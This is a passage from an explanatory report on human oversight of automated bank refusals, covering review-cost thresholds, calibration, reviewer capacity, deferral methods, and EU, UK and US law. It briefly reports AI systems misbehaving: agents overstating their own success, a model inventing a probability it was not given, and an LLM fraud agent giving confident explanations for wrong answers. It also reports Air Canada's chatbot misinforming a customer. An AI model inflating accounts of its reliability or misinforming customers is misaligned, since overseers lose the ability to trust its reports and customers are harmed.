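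p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·L.

The left side is the loss that the reviewer can expect to prevent. The right side is the cost of the reviewer's time plus the expected loss from overturning a correct resolution. Solving for *p* gives the threshold above which a case should go to a person:

p > (c + f·L) / ((d + f)·L).

Suppose an error costs $400, a review costs $6, and reviewers catch half the errors and overturn 2% of correct resolutions. The threshold chance of error is then $14 divided by $208, or about 6.7%. At a 10% chance of error, a review prevents an expected loss of $20 and costs $13.20 ($6 for the review itself and $7.20 in expected losses from overturning correct resolutions), for a net gain of $6.80.

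If an error costs $4,000, the threshold falls only to about 4.1%, because false overrides also cost more. With these reviewers, it never falls below about 3.8%, however large the sum. Sending every large claim to a person can therefore do harm if the system is already right on 98% of them. The bank would do better to review those cases more carefully. If spending $60 on each one raised detection to 90% and cut false overrides to 0.5%, the threshold for a $4,000 case would fall to 2.2%.

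*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) uses a simpler rule, under which an agent escalates when its chance of error exceeds the cost of review divided by the cost of a mistake. For the $400 case, that threshold is 1.5%. The rule assumes that the reviewer is always right, so a bank with ordinary reviewers would escalate far too many cases if it followed the rule.

### Whose loss counts?

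The answer depends heavily on what the bank includes in *L*. For a $100 dispute, counting only the disputed sum gives a threshold of 15.4%, so a refusal with a 10% chance of being wrong is sent without review. If a wrong refusal would also cause $300 of consequential harm (losses beyond the disputed sum, such as late fees), *L* is $400, the threshold falls to 6.7%, and the same refusal should go to a person.

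Even that threshold is too high. If a reviewer overturns a correct denial, the bank pays $100 to someone who wasn't owed it, but nobody incurs the $300 in late fees. With a loss of $400 for a wrong denial and $100 for a wrong override, the threshold falls to 4.0%.

A bank that counts only its own losses could reach the opposite conclusion, because it keeps the money when it wrongly refuses a claim. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) designed an escalation rule for content moderation and based the cost of a missed error on the revenue lost when customers leave. This made an error only about one and a half times as expensive as a review. If a bank did the same, it would assign little cost to an error affecting a customer who couldn't easily switch banks, even if the error left them unable to pay rent.

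### Can the bank trust the system's confidence?

The rule needs a realistic value for *p*. A system's confidence is *calibrated* if, for example, it is right on about 90% of the cases it scores at 90%. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that calibration isn't enough on its own. A system that is right on 95% of cases could score every case at 95% and be perfectly calibrated, but the scores wouldn't help anyone choose which cases to review.

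To check calibration, a bank can draw a random sample of closed cases, investigate them from scratch, group them by score and compare each group's score with the share that was right. The sample must include cases that no person reviewed. Here is an invented example with 1,000 cases:

| System's confidence | Cases | Actually right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 600 | 98% | 1 point |
| 95% | 300 | 88% | 7 points |
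| 80% | 100 | 65% | 15 points |

Expected calibration error, the usual summary, averages the gaps weighted by the number of cases, which gives 4.2 points here. But the largest gap does no harm in this example, because a $400 case with a score of 80% goes to a person anyway. The costly mistake is in the middle row, where the bank estimates a 5% chance of error, below the 6.7% threshold, and so reviews none of the cases. The true figure is 12%, and reviewing all 300 would have gained about $3,300.

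The bank can fix this by treating a score of 95% as 88% until it has newer evidence. It needs a large enough sample, because if 44 of 50 cases are right, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 94%.

Language models tend to be overconfident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents assessed a GPT model's finished work on 100 coding tasks and put its chance of success at 73% on average. It had succeeded on 35%. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that agents' stated confidence is useful for ranking tasks but can't serve as a probability until someone recalibrates it.

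DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions that people had already made, including loan approvals, and asked each model to predict the human decision and then either act on its prediction or escalate. The models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the comparisons. They also differed in how cautious they were. When the researchers told the models how accurate a prediction was likely to be, GPT-5-mini was more likely to act than escalate once that accuracy exceeded about 53%, while the threshold for GPT-5-nano was about 91%.

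A bank that swaps one model for another could unintentionally change how many cases reach its staff. Telling GPT-5-mini the cost of a mistake and letting it reason for longer raised its share of correct escalation decisions from 65% to 87%. A smaller model that the researchers trained to do the cost calculation got almost every decision right, but only when they supplied the probability. When they didn't, the model made one up, and its score fell to about 84%. It seems safer for the bank to calculate the threshold in ordinary software and use the model's confidence only as an input, after recalibrating it.

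### What if there aren't enough reviewers?

When staff can't review every case above the threshold, the bank should start with those where a review gains the most. Suppose it makes 1,000 refusals a day and its staff can check 200. With the same reviewers as before, the gains are:

| Type of refusal | Cases a day | Chance of error | Loss from an error | Net benefit per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
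| Frozen account | 20 | 15% | $4,000 | $226.00 |
| Large sum | 40 | 8% | $2,000 | $37.20 |
| Uncertain | 60 | 20% | $400 | $27.60 |
| Slightly uncertain | 80 | 10% | $400 | $6.80 |
| Routine | 800 | 1% | $400 | −$11.92 |

On a normal day, staff review everything except the routine cases and gain about $8,200. If volume triples, as it might in a surge like Bank of America's, 600 cases are worth reviewing, but staff can still handle only 200. If they take the most valuable first, they check all the frozen accounts and large sums but only 20 of the 180 uncertain cases, and gain about $18,600. If they start with the cases where the system is least confident, they gain only about $9,500, because they spend most of the day on $400 disputes.

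Either way, 400 cases that deserved a review don't get one. With the better ranking, about 56 of them are wrong denials. The threshold for a $400 case has in effect risen from 6.7% to 20%, and customers with the same claim get less protection than they would have a week earlier.

Staff could check all 600 cases by spending a third of the time on each, but they might catch fewer errors. If the detection rate fell from 50% to 20% and the false override rate stayed the same, the total gain would be only about $3,300, even with the lower cost per review, and reviews of the large sums would do more harm than good.

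*A new perspective on classification* (Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues, 2022) supports ranking cases by value. In tests on several business problems, models trained to rank cases by expected profit under limited capacity earned more than models trained only to classify them.

In the PixSim simulation, fraud losses rose when a bank had too few staff to review its alerts in time. A bank in Brazil may hold a suspicious Pix payment for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night, and in the simulation any payment that nobody has reviewed by then goes through. With six analysts, the bank lost 12% of the money at stake in fraud under a fixed rule that ignored the queue, sending risky payments to staff and blocking the riskiest. With three analysts, 77% of the alerts expired unreviewed and the loss rose to 32%. A rule that raised its threshold as the queue grew did about as well with three analysts,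 losing 31%, but worse with six, losing 22%.

Scheduling also made a large difference. When Zeimarani and colleagues spread the analysts' hours evenly over the day, 52% of the fixed rule's alerts expired. When they matched the same hours to when payments arrived, only 2% did. These results come from a simulation based on the Brazilian central bank's data.

### Learning when to defer

The cost rule treats all reviewers as equally good. Methods for *learning to defer* estimate, for each case, whether a particular person is more likely to be right than the model. A bank might find that one analyst is good with forged documents and another with stolen cards, and assign cases accordingly.

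*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) applied this to fraud in bank account applications. The team, mostly from the fraud-detection company Feedzai, used a dataset of one million synthetic applications, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. One statistical model flagged suspicious applications, which the researchers then divided among a second model and nine simulated analysts, each with a limited workload and their own pattern of mistakes.

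In one of the main scenarios, errors cost 4.58 units per 100 flagged applications when the model decided every case, 4.0 when cases were shared at random among the model and the analysts, and 3.4 when the new method assigned them. Across all scenarios, the method cut the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%. It was clearly better than the alternatives in five of the six scenarios, but no better than random assignment in the sixth. So the method can lose most of its ability to choose the right analyst when the costs change.

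In the experiment's main scenarios, wrongly rejecting an honest applicant counted as only 0.057 of a missed fraud, so rejecting 17 honest people counted as less harm than accepting one fraudster. The simulated analysts in the scenario above followed this weighting, and about 73% of the applicants they rejected were honest. A method can therefore treat customers badly even if it follows the weighting perfectly.

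The analysts were simulated because real data is scarce. *FiFAR* (2023), a dataset with 50 synthetic fraud analysts, exists for the same reason. Many methods need a person's decision on every case, but *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) explains that real fraud analysts see only the cases where the model has low confidence. Alves and colleagues' method is more practical because it needs only one analyst's decision per case. People also make worse decisions as they tire, and *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang and Rosewarne, 2026) accounts for this in choosing when to defer to them. None of these experiments shows how much a real bank would gain.

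Another option is to pass uncertain cases to a second AI. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, Sharma (2026) had a language-model agent investigate payments that were hard for a statistical model to classify, using the transaction details, the fraud score and similar past cases. The agent was right 65.0% of the time, compared with 71.7% for applying a cut-off to the score. When the two disagreed, the agent was usually wrong, and it gave a coherent explanation each time. The payments were synthetic, but the result is a good reason to test such an agent before letting it replace a person.

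### Limiting the damage without reviewing first

A bank can also limit losses from an agent's mistakes by capping how much the agent can spend in one action. Brazil limits Pix transfers from personal accounts to 1,000 reais between 8 p.m. and 6 a.m. unless the customer has raised the limit. A refund agent needs a cap on the total as well as on each payment, since 50 refunds of $99 cost as much as one of $4,950. The cap should also apply to refusals, because an agent that may refund up to $100 but refuse any amount can resolve a $5,000 claim only by refusing it.

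Delays give people time to notice a mistake before it becomes permanent. They work only if someone uses that time, as the expired alerts in Brazil show. They can also hurt an honest customer with an urgent bill.

With provisional credit, the bank goes without the money during the wait instead of the customer. In the surge above, the bank could credit the 400 customers whose $400 claims it had no time to review, then check the claims later. It would advance $160,000, of which about $138,000 would go to people who weren't owed it. If the bank failed to recover about 4% of those undeserved credits, the loss would cancel the gain of about $6,000 from the later reviews. This calculation leaves out how much honest customers benefit from having their money in the meantime, and US law sometimes requires the credit anyway.

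The most promising alternative is to approve claims automatically but have a person review every refusal. The cost rule supports treating the two differently. If a claim is for $400 and wrongly refusing it causes another $600 of harm, a refusal is worth reviewing when the chance of error is above 2.8%, but an approval only when it is above 11.8%. The rule doesn't justify reviewing refusals that are almost certainly right, but a bank rarely finds out about its wrong refusals, so its estimate of *p* is least reliable for these cases.

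The hypothetical bank from the start refused 1,150 claims of $100, 450 of them wrongly. Reviewing all of those refusals at $6 each would cost $6,900, return $22,500 to customers and pay $1,400 to people who weren't owed it. Customers would gain far more than the review costs, but for the bank all three amounts are extra spending, totaling $30,800, which is probably the main reason a bank wouldn't do it voluntarily.

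Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, let a statistical fraud score approve or block payments automatically only where random checks of past cases gave enough evidence that errors were below a set limit. In two of the three main datasets, covering online purchases and European card payments, the evidence was never good enough for automatic blocking, so a person decided whether to block a payment. Only the cryptocurrency dataset met the standard for automatic blocking. In the online-purchase data, the system approved 84% of payments automatically, and people reviewed 24% of all payments, including random checks of approved ones.

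### Does automatic approval invite fraud?

A serious objection to a bank approving small claims automatically is that fraudsters will learn to file them. Public data on how much fraud such rules attract is hard to find.

Having people review refusals adds little to the risk of fraud. If reviewers overturn 2% of correct refusals, 98% of the false claims that the system caught still go unpaid. The weak point is automatic approval, which a fully automated bank would also have. The bank can limit losses by capping each customer's total claims, and it can send a random share of approvals to a person so that fraudsters can't predict which claims will be reviewed.

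However, random checks take time to reveal a new kind of fraud. In Deng's results, the online-purchase system limited fraud to 2% of approved payments. If the bank had to allow for that rate rising by 0.05 percentage points a day, the share of payments it could safely approve automatically fell from 84% to 5%. But more checking also uses up the staff time that automation was meant to save. In one set of tests, people reviewed 23% of payments when the bank checked one in ten at random, and 38% when it checked three in ten.

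The case for automatic approval is also weaker when the customer wants to send money rather than get a refund. Approving a refund claim usually helps the customer, and the bank can often recover the money if it made a mistake, but approving an instant transfer may send a fraud victim's savings to a thief. For these payments, a short hold and a phone call may be better for the customer than immediate approval.

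## What do the law and regulators require of human oversight?

Banks have little financial reason to review their refusals, and the law puts only limited pressure on them to do so. No general rule in the EU, the UK or the US requires a person to approve each automated decision about a customer's money. Most of the rules apply after the decision and entitle the customer to a reason for it or a review by a person.

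Some of these rights apply only if no person was really involved in the first decision, so lawyers have to work out when a person's involvement counts as real. For example, a bank might pay someone to click "confirm" on 400 refusals a day. If those clicks count, the bank avoids the rules on automated decisions, and its customers lose those rights even though nobody has properly reviewed their cases.

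### When the score is already the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The rule can cover any type of software, from a filter with three conditions to a language model.

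A firm can still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the customer, if the customer explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it. When the firm relies on a contract or consent, it must let the customer have a person intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

In 2018 the EU's data protection authorities issued guidelines on what human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22. The reviewer must make more than a token gesture, must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Bank of America's call-centre staff would lack the required authority because they couldn't reverse a refusal. A reviewer who has two minutes and sees only a reason code probably couldn't consider all the relevant data, whatever their job title.

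The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her, it gave her the score and outlined its method but kept the details secret. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that the lender made the decisions.

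The court disagreed and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders refused almost every consumer loan application with a low score. If the score counted only as preparation, Article 22 would not cover SCHUFA, and the customer couldn't get an explanation from the lender, which had never seen the calculation.

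The ruling concerns two separate companies, but the same reasoning could apply within one bank. If a model in one department produces a score and a clerk in another refuses nearly everyone below the cut-off, the clerk's signature adds little oversight. The court did not define "draws strongly". A clerk might follow the score in 98% of cases because they never check it, or because they check it carefully and it is usually right, so the rate of agreement doesn't show which is happening.

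The test also doesn't measure errors, so a person's involvement can count as real in law and still make decisions worse. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the professionals did not draw strongly on the AI's advice, but the bankers among them would have earned more by following it.

### Explaining a refusal

A customer can't contest a score without knowing what went into it. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on how much a firm must explain. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and the customer wanted to know why.

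The GDPR entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court held that the firm must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a long description of every step is enough. The firm might comply by telling the customer how much different data would have changed the result, for example that the application would have passed without one missed payment. If the firm says the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which then decides what the customer may see.

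The words "actually applied" are a problem for firms that let a language model write their refusal letters. A fluent paragraph about the customer's payment history isn't an adequate explanation if the score depended on their address. With a statistical model, the firm can change one entry and rerun the calculation to see how the result changes. It can try the same test with an AI agent, but would need to repeat it many times before telling a customer what made the difference, because the agent's answer may change by chance.

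The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, sets a more direct rule for consumer lending. A customer can ask for human intervention whenever the lender's assessment of their creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data. The customer can get an explanation, give their view and ask for a review of the decision. This right applies even if the decision wasn't solely automated, so a lender can't avoid it by adding a human to the process, and borrowers have much less need to argue over whether a human's involvement was real.

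### The overseer in the EU AI Act

The GDPR gives customers a way to reach a person after a decision, while the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on firms beforehand. Under Article 14 of the Act, the company that develops a "high-risk" AI system (the provider) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The firm that uses the system (the deployer) must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A bank that builds and uses its own credit model has both sets of duties.

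The EU AI Act doesn't require the people overseeing a bank's model to approve each credit decision, though it does require at least two people to confirm certain biometric identifications before anyone acts on them. A lender could let its model refuse loans while a supervisor monitors the results, provided the supervisor can intervene effectively and the arrangement suits the risk.

The Act's high-risk list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, and systems that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. It excludes systems for detecting financial fraud and doesn't mention payment disputes, refunds or invoice disputes. The credit entry covers only natural persons, so credit checks on companies fall outside it. According to the Act's preamble, software that only follows rules written by people doesn't count as AI.

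Article 14 would therefore not have covered Bank of America's filter, both because it was a fraud control and because it used fixed rules. It probably would not cover the German lenders' traffic lights either. This may be a sensible limit for a law about AI, but it excludes much of the best-documented harm to bank customers.

The duties have not yet begun, even for credit scoring. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in 2026 the EU postponed them until 2 December 2027. Until then, someone refused credit in the EU has to rely on the data protection and consumer credit rules.

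Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider, the company that supplied the software, to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision in EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. One of their concerns is that the duty falls on the provider, while the bias occurs at the bank that uses the system. Psychological research suggests that the bias depends partly on the reviewer's motivation and workplace. The provider can put a warning on the screen, but it can't give the bank's staff more time per case.

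Being aware of a bias also doesn't necessarily remove it, especially when the system is right most of the time. Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether the law should regulate the risk itself, and suggest the technical standards now being written for the Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI.

Enforcement would also be difficult. To prove that automation bias affected a decision, a regulator would need to know what an unbiased reviewer would have decided, and Laux and Ruschemeier point out that this is often hard or impossible to establish. It is probably easier for disputed payments, where an investigator can sometimes find out who used the card, than for refused loans, but of the two, the Act covers only lending.

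### The UK holds the firm and its managers responsible

The UK kept a version of Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with more permissive rules that took effect on 5 February 2026. A firm no longer needs consent or a contract to automate most kinds of significant decision. It must still tell the customer about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

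Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, such as scoring a person on their data. The wording is clearer than the old Article 22, but a bank still has to decide what counts as meaningful involvement when a clerk has 200 cases in a queue.

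The law still sets tighter limits on automated decisions that use sensitive data, including health information. A customer might tell a bank's AI agent that they missed a payment because of a stroke. If the agent takes this into account, the bank may need explicit consent or a specific legal ground to decide without a person. Having the agent ignore the stroke would be a poor solution. Passing the case to a person avoids the legal problem, and the customer probably needs a person's help anyway.

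Financial firms also answer to the FCA, which has no separate rules for AI. GLACIS (2026), a vendor's guide, quotes the regulator as saying that prescriptive rules would be impractical because the technology changes every three to six months. The FCA relies instead on the existing Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named individuals responsible for each area of the business.

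The Consumer Duty applies to results, whether a person or an AI produced them. According to WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026), firms should test AI outputs for fairness, suitability and foreseeable harm where they affect eligibility or creditworthiness. So a bank can't defend a pattern of wrong denials by showing that a person signed each one, and the lack of a human signature doesn't by itself breach the Duty.

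Under the Senior Managers Regime, the FCA or the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks' financial soundness, can act against a manager personally. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, they can do so if the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. Kennedys' *Deploying AI in financial services in the UK* lists what a firm should be able to show: who owns the process, who approved it before launch, which controls apply, and how staff monitor and escalate problems.

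This responsibility falls on senior managers, who are better suited to it than the clerks a rule about reviewers would cover, because clerks can't decide that each case deserves 20 minutes. Managers also have more to lose if a regulator later asks why nobody ever looked at the refusals.

The regime is harder to apply when the AI acts first. Mills judges that it works well when people use AI as a tool, collaborate with it or take its recommendations. Oversight becomes more challenging when people act as approvers, and when they act as observers, a firm is likely to have difficulty demonstrating "meaningful human control". Someone at the firm remains accountable, but if a model's behaviour changed gradually over several months, the regulator may struggle to show what that person should have done differently.

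Mills made seven recommendations to the FCA's Board and executives in July 2026. They cover the boundary of regulation, coordination between authorities, more autonomous systems, the FCA's AI testing lab, customers' own AI agents, the FCA's use of AI, and a public service to help people with their finances. None would require a person to approve financial decisions. The FCA describes them as recommendations for its leaders to consider. Its chair, Ashley Alder, welcomed the report but did not promise to adopt every recommendation.

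The third recommendation matters most for oversight. Mills wants the FCA to track how far firms are moving towards the approver and observer roles, clarify which "reasonable steps" managers should take, and make firms demonstrate that their controls work after launch as well as before. The fifth recommendation would set standards for agents acting on behalf of customers, including proof of what the customer authorised. Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026) notes that if a bank can't tell who would pay for an outside agent's mistake, it will probably ask the customer to confirm every step. People would then stay involved because liability is uncertain, which is a fairly arbitrary reason.

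Freshfields also reads the Mills report as questioning whether a human in the loop is a safeguard unless that person has the right information and can probe the AI's answer. Firms would have to decide where they need human approval, what the reviewer should see and how to record the reviewer's challenges. This is consistent with the experimental evidence and more useful than the word "meaningful" on its own.

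### What the FCA has added since July

Firms and Parliament have asked for more detail. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the FCA publish practical guidance by the end of the year, including on how much assurance senior managers should have before AI harms someone. The FCA responded on 19 October with *AI in financial services* (2026), a set of examples drawn from its supervision, its work with industry and its testing lab. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists the main subjects as the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience.

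These examples are not binding. But before they came out, Ropes & Gray (2026) predicted that they would influence the questions supervisors ask and that boards and compliance teams would treat them as a reference point. In Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), however, Rundle argues that they do little to clarify what the regulator expects.

On 24 November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. According to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026), its central message is that a firm and its senior managers keep their regulatory obligations when the firm uses an agent. They can't escape those obligations by blaming the supplier, but the law doesn't specify how many refusals a manager should sample each month.

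The vagueness has the advantage of making firms think about whether their reviewers catch errors. If the FCA specified, say, one reviewer per 500 cases, firms would hire exactly that many and stop thinking about it. But vague rules may also lead cautious managers to avoid useful automation, and careless managers may not learn what "reasonable" meant until customers have lost money.

### American law asks for reasons

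US federal law places less emphasis on who makes the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender must generally tell a consumer within 30 days of a completed application whether it has approved or refused credit. If it refuses, it must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant of their right to ask for them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

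In 2022 the CFPB stated that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit even when they use complex algorithms, so a lender that can't work out why its model rejected someone can't lawfully use the model for that decision. The next year it added that a lender can't just pick the closest reason from a standard form. If a lender cut someone's credit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

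These were interpretations of Regulation B, which still binds lenders, but the CFPB has since changed many of its other positions. In May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents. That November it proposed to end "disparate impact" claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and it finalised the change in 2026. Such claims challenge practices that disadvantage a protected group, and they don't require proof of intent. A lender therefore has less reason under this Act to check whether its model unintentionally refuses more women than men. It must still tell each woman why it refused her, but she can't tell from her own letter whether the model refuses women more often.

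States have filled part of the gap. In July 2025, Massachusetts' attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest after alleging that it had failed to test its AI underwriting models for unfair results. The case relied on existing consumer protection and lending law, so a state doesn't need an AI law to act.

The state AI laws already in force do little to require human involvement in financial decisions. Since January 2026, Texas has banned the use of AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully, but unequal results alone don't prove intent. Utah's law, in force since 2024, requires businesses to tell customers in some situations that they are dealing with generative AI. It also prevents businesses from defending against a consumer protection claim by saying that the AI made the offending statement.

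Two stronger sets of rules start on 1 January 2027. Colorado's new law will let people ask for human review of certain adverse decisions. It replaces a broader 2024 AI law that never took effect. California's rules will cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, including in lending. Under those rules, a person counts as involved in a decision only if they know how to interpret the technology's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

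California's test for what counts as a real reviewer is the most concrete of those described here, and a bank could turn it into a checklist for its reviewers. However, the test may rarely apply to banks, because the state's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the federal financial privacy law, which includes much of what banks hold about their customers.

The differences become clearer if two decisions are followed through the rules, assuming that nobody reviews either before it reaches the customer.

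| Rules | A model refuses a consumer loan | A filter refuses a $100 payment claim |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection | The customer can usually bring in a person and contest the refusal | The same, if the effect is legal or similarly significant |
| EU consumer credit | The customer can ask for an explanation and a human review | Not covered |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | The lender must assign a competent overseer | Not on the high-risk list |
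| UK data protection | The customer can bring in a person and contest the refusal | The same, if the effect is legal or similarly significant |
| US federal law | The lender must give specific reasons, or offer them on request | The bank must investigate reasonably under Regulation E |

Neither American rule mentions a human reviewer, but Regulation E was enough for the CFPB to act against Bank of America.

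### Who answers for a chatbot?

A Canadian case shows that a firm can be liable for its software even where no law requires human oversight. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the lower fare within 90 days. The chatbot's answer linked to another page on the site, which explained that the airline didn't allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought his tickets and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused to give him the lower fare.

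In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay Moffatt, a customer, C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, over inaccurate information from its website chatbot. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and that a customer had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another.

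The Air Canada ruling was a small-claims decision, so it doesn't bind other courts, even in Canada. The airline also gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so people who cite the case as an example of a language model making something up are guessing. But the outcome didn't depend on the technology. Mills notes that AI systems have no legal personality in the UK either, and nobody can sue or prosecute them.

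The decision gives a firm a good reason to check what its chatbot promises. It does less for customers a chatbot wrongly turns away. Moffatt had a screenshot, a specific promise and a ticket he had bought because of it. If a bank's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that the deadline for a refund has passed, the customer may just close the chat. They would have to discover the mistake before they could complain or sue.

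### Does requiring a person help?

*Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) identifies three ways human oversight might make AI decisions fairer. A person can correct errors and bias, be held accountable, and respond with empathy to circumstances the system ignores. The paper concludes that the AI Act only partly supports these aims, for reasons including its lack of provisions on how organisations should arrange oversight or how long it should last.

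The first argument is weaker than it looks, because reviewers can add more errors than they remove, as in the earlier example of 10,000 cases. Those reviewers had authority, read the cases and often disagreed with the machine, so they could well satisfy every legal test above. Corrêa and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers may rely too much on the machine or have too little time or knowledge, but still prefer the extra safeguard, at least from a regulator's point of view. Whether it is better for customers depends on how good the reviewers are.

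Accountability is a better reason, but it doesn't require someone to check each case. Air Canada had to pay even though no reviewer was involved, and the FCA holds firms and senior managers responsible for their agents. Adding a junior employee to review cases could obscure who is at fault. If the employee has two minutes to check each refusal, the bank may blame them for missing an error that a manager's staffing decision made almost impossible to catch.

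The third argument is the strongest, and the German borrower with the severance payment is a good example. Designers can't list every unusual situation beforehand, even though a system could ask better questions and a language model may be able to take account of the answers. A customer in trouble therefore needs to reach someone with the power to make an exception. This supports giving people the right to reach a person when they need one more than it supports involving a person in every case.

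Critics also say that oversight rules give false comfort. The 2021 review *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* argued that such rules can make faulty systems seem legitimate, because officials can approve an algorithm assuming that staff will catch its mistakes. It proposed requiring agencies to show first that the oversight works. The evidence on reviewers makes the criticism hard to dismiss. If a bank tells its board, regulator and customers that a person checks every refusal, they might all worry less about the model.

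This criticism applies most to rules that remove other protections when a person is involved. Under the original Article 22, a firm gains a legal advantage by adding a person to the process, and the SCHUFA ruling only partly removes that incentive. The new consumer credit rules avoid this problem because borrowers keep the right to a review whether or not a clerk was involved.

One weakness of a right to ask for human review is that most people don't ask. The hypothetical bank described at the start wrongly refused 450 claims of $100 each. If one in ten of those customers asks for a review and reviewers catch half the errors, about 22 customers get their money. If the bank reviews every refusal, about 225 do. A legislator who looked only at the quality of the reviews would miss this difference.

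Removing the requirement for a human without replacing it would be worse, since a bank would then have even less reason to find its wrong denials. Regulation E is a more promising model because it specifies work that the bank must do before refusing a claim, and a regulator can check the file to see whether the bank did it. The regulator can prove much more easily that nobody asked for the cash-machine footage than that a reviewer wasn't sufficiently aware of automation bias.

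A law along these lines could require firms to consider the relevant evidence before refusing a customer, measure how often refusals are wrong, and give customers access to someone who can reverse a refusal. An AI agent could do much of the first task. Firms would choose where to put their reviewers, but would have to show that the reviewers reduced errors. This would be more demanding than requiring a signature, and banks with good reviewers would find it easiest to comply.

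## How do banks test and monitor these systems?

A bank needs to know how many errors occur before it can show that its reviewers reduce them or that its software makes few. Measuring errors is part of *assurance*, the testing, monitoring and independent checking that give grounds for trusting a system. Banks already have a discipline for this, *model risk management*, which they developed for statistical models such as credit scores. Its central idea is that people who didn't build a model should look for its flaws, both before and after the bank starts relying on it.

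### One agent's route to launch

Take a hypothetical bank that wants an AI agent to resolve disputed card payments of up to $500. The agent would read the customer's report, look up records, write to the merchant, and then pay or refuse the claim. Banks organise this work differently, but the checks might run in this order:

| Stage | Who does it | What the bank learns |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory and risk rating | The disputes department registers the agent and the risk team rates it | What the agent may do and how much harm it could cause |
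| Independent validation | Specialists who did not build the agent | Whether the design makes sense and where it is weak |
| Tests on past cases | The developers, with validators choosing some of the cases | How often the agent reaches the right answer |
| Shadow running | Disputes staff, with investigators settling disagreements | How the agent compares with staff on new cases |
| Limited release | The disputes department, within limits that the risk team sets | How real customers and merchants respond |
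| Monitoring and shutdown | The disputes department watches, the risk team can stop the agent, and internal auditors check both | Whether the agent is getting worse, and whether the bank can cope without it |

A bank can only test the systems it knows it has, so testing depends on a complete inventory. The consultancy Oliver Wyman (2025) brought together model risk managers from ten banks and building societies, and their discussion confirmed that early AI projects had exposed gaps in inventories, monitoring and validation. Oliver Wyman has a reason to find such problems because it advises banks on them, but the managers had little reason to exaggerate problems at their own institutions.

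The risk rating depends on what the agent can do. Certavixx Technologies, a company, illustrated this in its response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators. The same language model could do very different amounts of harm depending on whether it drafts research summaries, recommends credit decisions to an underwriter, or makes payments. In a framework for its examiners, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises US national banks, similarly notes that a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. On that basis, Bank of America's filter would have been rated near the top for risk, although it had only three conditions.

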